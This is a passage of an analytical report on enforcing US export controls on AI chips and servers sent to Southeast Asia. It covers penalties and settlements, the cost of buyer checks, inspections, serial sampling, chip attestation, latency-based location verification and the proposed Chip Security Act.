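BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum civil penalty as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum dates from January 2025 and rises with inflation. If the invented order were a violation, the maximum would be $240 million. Flying the servers to Malaysia would cost about $1 million at the $2,000 each assumed earlier, so a forwarder's possible penalty is far larger than its fee. BIS can also bar a company from trade subject to the EAR, which could put a server reseller out of business.

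In its annual report for fiscal 2025, BIS describes an 18-fold increase in actual penalties from the roughly $16 million it collected in 2024. The actions it highlights include a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems for supplying chip-design software and hardware to companies on the Entity List.

*BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) describes three settlements from the first two months of 2026. *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015 for Apparent Violations* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026) summarises a fourth, from October, between a freight forwarder and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions.

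| Company | Penalty | What the regulator alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Exyte, engineering | $1.5 million | Deliveries within China of parts worth $2.85 million to a listed chipmaker |
| Applied Materials, chip-making equipment | About $252 million | Unlicensed exports to a listed Chinese chipmaker, mostly through South Korea |
| Teledyne FLIR, thermal cameras | $1 million | Wrong valuations, missing records and eight shipments to a listed address |
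| Pegasus, freight forwarding | $175,015 | Shipment of a machine from a sanctioned Chinese supplier |

The Applied Materials case is the most instructive for a server maker with factories in several countries. The company's trade staff reasoned that substantial work on the equipment in South Korea made it a foreign product. BIS replied that this test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. A server with a certificate of Malaysian origin may therefore still be subject to American export controls. Applied Materials also has to complete two annual audits, and the employees and executives responsible for the shipments have left the company.

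Exyte's case concerned ordinary parts, such as flowmeters and voltage-dip protectors, which never left China during the transfers. Exyte reported itself and paid about half the value of its goods, whereas Applied Materials paid about twice the value of its goods. The cases differed in many ways, but the comparison supports Edwards's advice that prompt disclosure can reduce a penalty.

Teledyne's eight shipments in 2024 went to an address on the Entity List. BIS began listing addresses without company names in June that year, to make it harder for shell companies to evade the list by changing their names. A supplier that screens only names will miss these addresses. But many small companies in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur share an office tower or a company secretary's address, so a supplier that finds a match needs to check the floor and the tenant before drawing a conclusion.

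Pegasus, a forwarder with about a dozen employees, had told them early in 2023 to check the parties to each transaction against the sanctions list, but it still arranged the shipment without recognising the supplier. It also failed at first to answer a subpoena fully. OFAC announced the settlement on 9 October in its *Settlement Agreement* (2026). The case involved counter-narcotics sanctions, but it shows that a forwarder cannot expect a regulator to excuse weak screening because the company is small.

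None of these settlements concerned accelerators, and no civil penalty against a forwarder over diverted AI chips appears to have become public. The settlements are still a fair guide to what regulators expect. The four companies paid because they had misread a rule, lost a record or overlooked a name or address they could have looked up, not because a skilled forger had deceived them.

### Who bears the cost of the checks

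Small buyers have good reason to complain about these checks. Suppose a full check costs a supplier $20,000 in staff time, legal fees and a site visit. That is less than 0.02 per cent of the $120 million order but about 4 per cent of an order for two servers. Small companies are also more likely to be new, work from a shared office and have a poor website, so they raise more red flags. The supplier may decide it is cheaper to refuse the order. An honest start-up in Penang then buys from a less careful dealer at a higher price, or does without.

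Suppliers have an incentive to be stricter still, because accepting a bad customer may bring a penalty of twice the sale's value, while refusing a good one loses only the sale. By July 2026, Nvidia was reportedly tightening its checks on AI servers after the Supermicro investigations (Chen, 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*).

Uncertainty adds to the cost. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes penalties rising while government training and outreach slow down. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) makes a similar point about the Commerce Department and proposes steps to keep the burden manageable. Large manufacturers can hire lawyers to make up for the reduced guidance, but a reseller with six employees has to guess what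 the rules require.

The first reason for stricter checks is that the government can do little alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, says its investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle. Torres Trade Law reports that the administration has asked to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and add 370 positions. Even with that money, BIS cannot visit every data centre before every delivery. The supplier is already talking to the buyer and can ask for a lease at little extra cost.

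According to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*, David Peters, head of export enforcement at BIS, argues that current fines are too low to punish and deter offenders or to create a "culture of compliance". He has a point about deliberate smugglers, who may treat a fine as a business cost. It is less clear that higher fines would improve honest suppliers' checks. Clearer instructions might help these suppliers more, since they can break a rule simply by misunderstanding it.

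The depth of the check should probably depend on the amount of computing power ordered. NYU Compliance & Enforcement argues that applying the same diligence to every customer wastes effort on those who pose little risk. A university that wants two servers could give its address, its purpose and its supplier's installation date, while a new company that wants 500 would have to provide the full set of documents and accept a visit. The supplier would have to add up each buyer's orders over the year, including those of the buyer's affiliates. Otherwise, a large buyer could avoid the full check by ordering a few servers at a time.

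## Verifying location after delivery

A supplier can check a buyer thoroughly before delivery and still not know where the servers are months later. There are four main ways to find out: a government can send an inspector, the supplier or an independent auditor can visit, someone can compare serial numbers and repair records, or the chip can respond to a timed signal.

| Method | Who has to agree | What it can show | Main weakness |
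|---|---|---|---|
| Government end-use check | The company and usually its government | The equipment was on site that day | Very few inspectors |
| Supplier or third-party audit | The company, normally in its contract | The same, at more sites | The auditor may want to please whoever pays |
| Serial-number and service records | Whoever holds the records | Who bought a machine and where it last needed repair | Owners can swap labels or use other repairers |
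| Timed reply from the chip | The operator, unless a law or contract requires it | The chip is within a certain distance of a test server | The chip has to be on and connected |

### Government inspections

BIS makes some end-use checks before it grants a licence and others after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the steps. A specialist at BIS uses export records, licences and intelligence reports to pick a shipment, and notifies the company, its government or both. An officer, usually stationed abroad, arranges the visit with the American embassy and the host government, goes to the site and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the end user has the goods and is following the rules, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. The rating is "unverified" if the officer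 could not complete the check, for instance because nobody could find the company.

American officers have no power to enter a building in Johor, so they need consent. Singapore's government described even the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed as voluntary. But BIS can restrict trade with companies it is unable to check. Under a policy of October 2022, it begins the process of adding a company to its Unverified List if the host government has prevented a check for 60 days, and exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply companies on that list. After another 60 days, it begins the process of adding the company to the Entity List. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, told a Senate committee that BIS had put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List in 2023 over late checks. Such a listing is weak evidence of diversion, since the government may have caused the delay rather than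 the company.

BIS has few people for this work. In July 2026 its head told Congress that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The whole enforcement unit had 299 positions. A year earlier, BIS had 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios (2025), though the two overseas figures may not count exactly the same jobs. BIS has long had an officer in Singapore, but it does not appear to have published a current number of officers or checks for Southeast Asia. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) notes that one officer often covers several countries.

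The inspector general's auditors counted 2,988 checks worldwide in the two fiscal years to September 2023, or about 1,500 a year, when BIS had 12 people stationed abroad. If those 12 had made every check, each would have averaged about 125 a year. At that pace, 25 officials could make about 3,100. Southeast Asia had 306 working data centres in August 2026, so visiting each of them once a year would take about a tenth of those checks. But the same officials also inspect aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else under the EAR, and counting the servers in a large data centre takes much longer than visiting a small importer.

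The paperwork is also often incomplete. The auditors examined 157 checks on goods that might have gone to Russia or Belarus, and in 111 of them staff had left supporting records out of the official system. In seven cases staff could not find any documents, not even the officer's trip report. The audit was not about accelerators, but it is a good reason to ask what an officer counted before relying on a favourable rating.

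### Matching machines to a list

An inspector needs a complete list of the servers to look for. BIS's records are of little use for this, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), because they list what exporters have shipped over the years, not what should be in a particular building today. The general record-keeping rule does not require companies to keep inventory logs, but data centres in the Data Center Validated End User programme must keep them and report twice a year. Elsewhere, the inspector needs the serial numbers from the server maker.

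Checking every machine may take days, so inspectors check a sample. As with the split consignment from Taoyuan, they should draw it from the supplier's list and not from the racks. The size of the sample depends on how small a loss the inspector wants to detect. For the invented order of 500 servers in Johor, the figures are:

| Servers missing from the 500 | Random serial numbers needed for a 95 per cent chance of picking a missing one |
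|---|---|
| 200 | 6 |
| 50 | 28 |
| 5 | 225 |

An inspector can discover in an afternoon that a buyer has sent away a large part of its order. Smaller diversions are harder to detect. If five servers are gone, an inspector who checks 28 has about a 75 per cent chance of missing all five, so finding all 28 in place is weak evidence that none are gone. The operator must also not know in advance which servers will be checked, or it could prepare only those.

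A label on the casing is the weakest kind of match, as the alleged dummies in the Supermicro case illustrate. The operator of a running server can display each accelerator's number on a screen, but software can fake the display. The best method is attestation, in which the chip signs a random message from the inspector with a built-in secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows which chip holds that key. A dummy cannot sign the message, but attestation takes longer than checking labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking labels first and using attestation to confirm them.

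Even a perfect match shows only where a machine was on the day of the visit, and the operator can move it the next day. If an inspector finds the same server in its rack in March and again in September, it was probably not in China in between, since bringing it back would be risky and expensive. After the September visit, the inspector again has only the operator's word for where the server is.

### Audits, returns and repairs

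A supplier does not need a foreign government's help to inspect its customer's servers if the sales contract gives it the right. It can also send an independent auditor. BIS has no system for accrediting auditors, though Avellar and Grunewald would like to see one, so for now the supplier has to judge an auditor's competence and independence itself.

An auditor can inspect a data centre by live video, which is cheaper than travelling there. An employee walks through the site while the auditor tells them which way to turn, which server to open and what code to hold up to the camera. The instructions have to be unpredictable because AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections as moderately effective and in-person visits as highly effective.

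Avellar and Grunewald also propose an unusual alternative, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those accelerators to an American embassy or consulate, which would examine and return them. Inspectors would not have to travel, but the deadline may be too generous. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a courier could carry in a single accelerator with a day to spare. The proposal would require owners to use an established delivery company, but that does not help much if the courier gives the company the parcel in Kuala Lumpur. The method would work better if BIS asked for 50 accelerators at once.

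When a supplier replaces a broken accelerator under warranty, it learns the serial number and the address for the replacement without having to request evidence of location. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, whose staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, the 4,000 accelerators in the invented order would need about 18 replacements a year. If the supplier receives no warranty claims for a year, it should ask why. The servers may be in storage, or the owner may use an independent repairer, as owners of smuggled chips in China do.

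### Timing a reply from the chip

The fourth method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A test server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Without the signature, any computer near the test server could answer on the chip's behalf.

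A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. It has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a test server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. That rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, but not Johor, about 300 kilometres away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the limit is 4,000 kilometres, which includes Shenzhen and Shanghai.

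The slower reply does not show that the chip is in China. The formula treats all delay as distance, but cables rarely run straight, routers slow traffic, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A chip in Johor on a congested line could easily take 40 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to test again, although a fast one can rule out Shenzhen.

Radio links and some new kinds of fibre carry signals faster than ordinary fibre, at up to 300 kilometres per millisecond. At that speed, a 10-millisecond reply means the accelerator is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which still excludes Shenzhen. A 20-millisecond reply would exclude Shenzhen only if the signal went through ordinary fibre.

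The location of the test server matters as much as the reply time. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Bangkok would not rule out China, because the southern tip of Yunnan province is only a little over 800 kilometres away. A reply to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 kilometres, far from China, but that circle contains Singapore, Johor and Batam, which are in three countries with separate licensing and permit rules. Several test servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as feasible but relatively imprecise. It is well suited to distinguishing Johor from Shenzhen, but not from nearby Batam.

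An operator can cheat by delaying replies, which makes the chip's location less certain. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a fast private line could make a chip look closer than it is. This would fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but not one that calculates the maximum possible distance from the speed of light. The more serious dangers are that somebody takes over a test server, or copies the secret key of a chip in Shenzhen to a computer in Kuala Lumpur that then replies in its place.

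The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of test servers. The annual cost equals the price of 6 to 31 AI servers at $400,000 each.

### Nvidia's software and the H100 prototype

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that data-centre operators can install to monitor all their GPUs. The software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said the estimate would be about as good as those of other internet services, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Wccftech reports that the software indicates the country where the chip is running. Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on its latest chips, the Blackwell generation. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally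 available, and Nvidia says the service also uses attestation to check the GPUs' integrity.

Using the software is voluntary, which Tom's Hardware points out may limit its value against smuggling. Smugglers will not install it, but it could still help a supplier that requires buyers to do so, because the supplier could then ask about every chip it sold that fails to report.

The evidence that timing works on accelerators comes mainly from prototypes on H100s. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, calls the method one of the most promising. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as successful but "rudimentary", and do not report how accurately it located a chip. No field test in Southeast Asia with published error rates appears to exist, so nobody can say how many false alarms inspectors would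 face. Such a test would be simple to run. Researchers could put chips in known buildings in Johor, Batam and Bangkok, measure replies at different times of day for a month, and count how often a chip in a permitted place fails to prove it is there.

### Chips that stay silent, and chips that stay put

A supplier cannot use timing to locate a chip that is switched off or offline. This excludes chips in warehouses and chips in transit from the factory, which is when the hypothetical servers from Taoyuan were diverted. It also excludes servers that their owner keeps off the internet for security. A missing response is suspicious only if the supplier knows that the chip should be running. An operator could tell the supplier in advance about maintenance and storage, and accept a visit if a chip does not respond for longer than agreed.

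Location verification would also miss older equipment. The security features it needs first appeared in Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so it could not work on A100s. Diverted chips already in China are unlikely to receive new software from Nvidia.

The most important limit of location verification in this region is that it cannot detect remote use. A chip in Johor can respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds while a company in Beijing uses it to train a model. The chip is in the correct location, but the operator may still need a licence under the November rule. To find such cases, an inspector has to examine the operator's customer contracts, bills and records of how much computing power each customer received. Avellar and Grunewald call this a compute provisioning audit, and class it as a novel method of only medium effectiveness.

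### The Chip Security Act

No American law yet requires accelerators to report their location, but Congress may soon pass one. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). In early December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026)). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. According to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026),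 the text includes language from the act. As of 9 December Congress had not passed the final bill.

The committee's version of the act lets the Commerce Department choose how to verify chips' locations, although news reports often call it a tracking mandate. Within a year of the act becoming law, the department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. This could be a timed reply or a periodic audit at the approved site. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2025) also allowed an American-headquartered company to certify that it could account for all its chips. The department could therefore comply with the law without any chip reporting its location. The requirement also seems to apply when chips change hands or cross a border, so it might not cover servers already installed in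 Johor until somebody sells them.

Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal background, rightly notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits are not necessarily random, and that an operator that knows the date can prepare. Rehman also thinks a year is too long. The final text may differ from the March version on either point, and the department could still choose unannounced visits.

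In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster planned a bill that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, as well as verify their location, according to Reuters. The system would then be able to disable equipment, which many foreign buyers fear.

### Security, privacy and sales

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of "back doors" (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, pointing to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors, spyware or kill switches, which would let someone disable them remotely. Beijing has since also objected to the chip measures in the defence bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

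Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that timing a chip's answer requires neither a back door nor a kill switch, and neither does the act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier draft of the act prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. But the security objection applies even without a deliberate back door. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory location features could create new vulnerabilities. Attackers can probe any software that answers outside messages, and a flaw in it could affect every chip that runs it. The risk should be small if the software can only sign a number, and larger if manufacturers build it into a monitoring service with many other functions.

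A timed reply reveals roughly where a chip is and that it is switched on. Nvidia's monitoring software also collects data such as power use and temperature, from which a supplier might work out how busy a customer is. A cloud company could reasonably accept timed replies but refuse the monitoring software on privacy grounds.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has also questioned whether a mandate would work. In March 2026 it called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's release of location software makes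 Foster's account easy to believe, but does not show that the method would work for every customer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, complains that the industry wants proof from worldwide use before it will allow any such use.

Nvidia worries that foreign customers will trust its chips less and buy from competitors. But companies supporting the act argue, in a letter described in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, that Washington has less reason to restrict sales to Malaysia or Indonesia if sellers can show that chips have stayed there. Both effects are plausible. A buyer in Johor that now needs an American licence would probably accept a timed signal in exchange for a faster decision. So far, however, proving where its chips are does not exempt a Malaysian company from the November rule's licence requirement.
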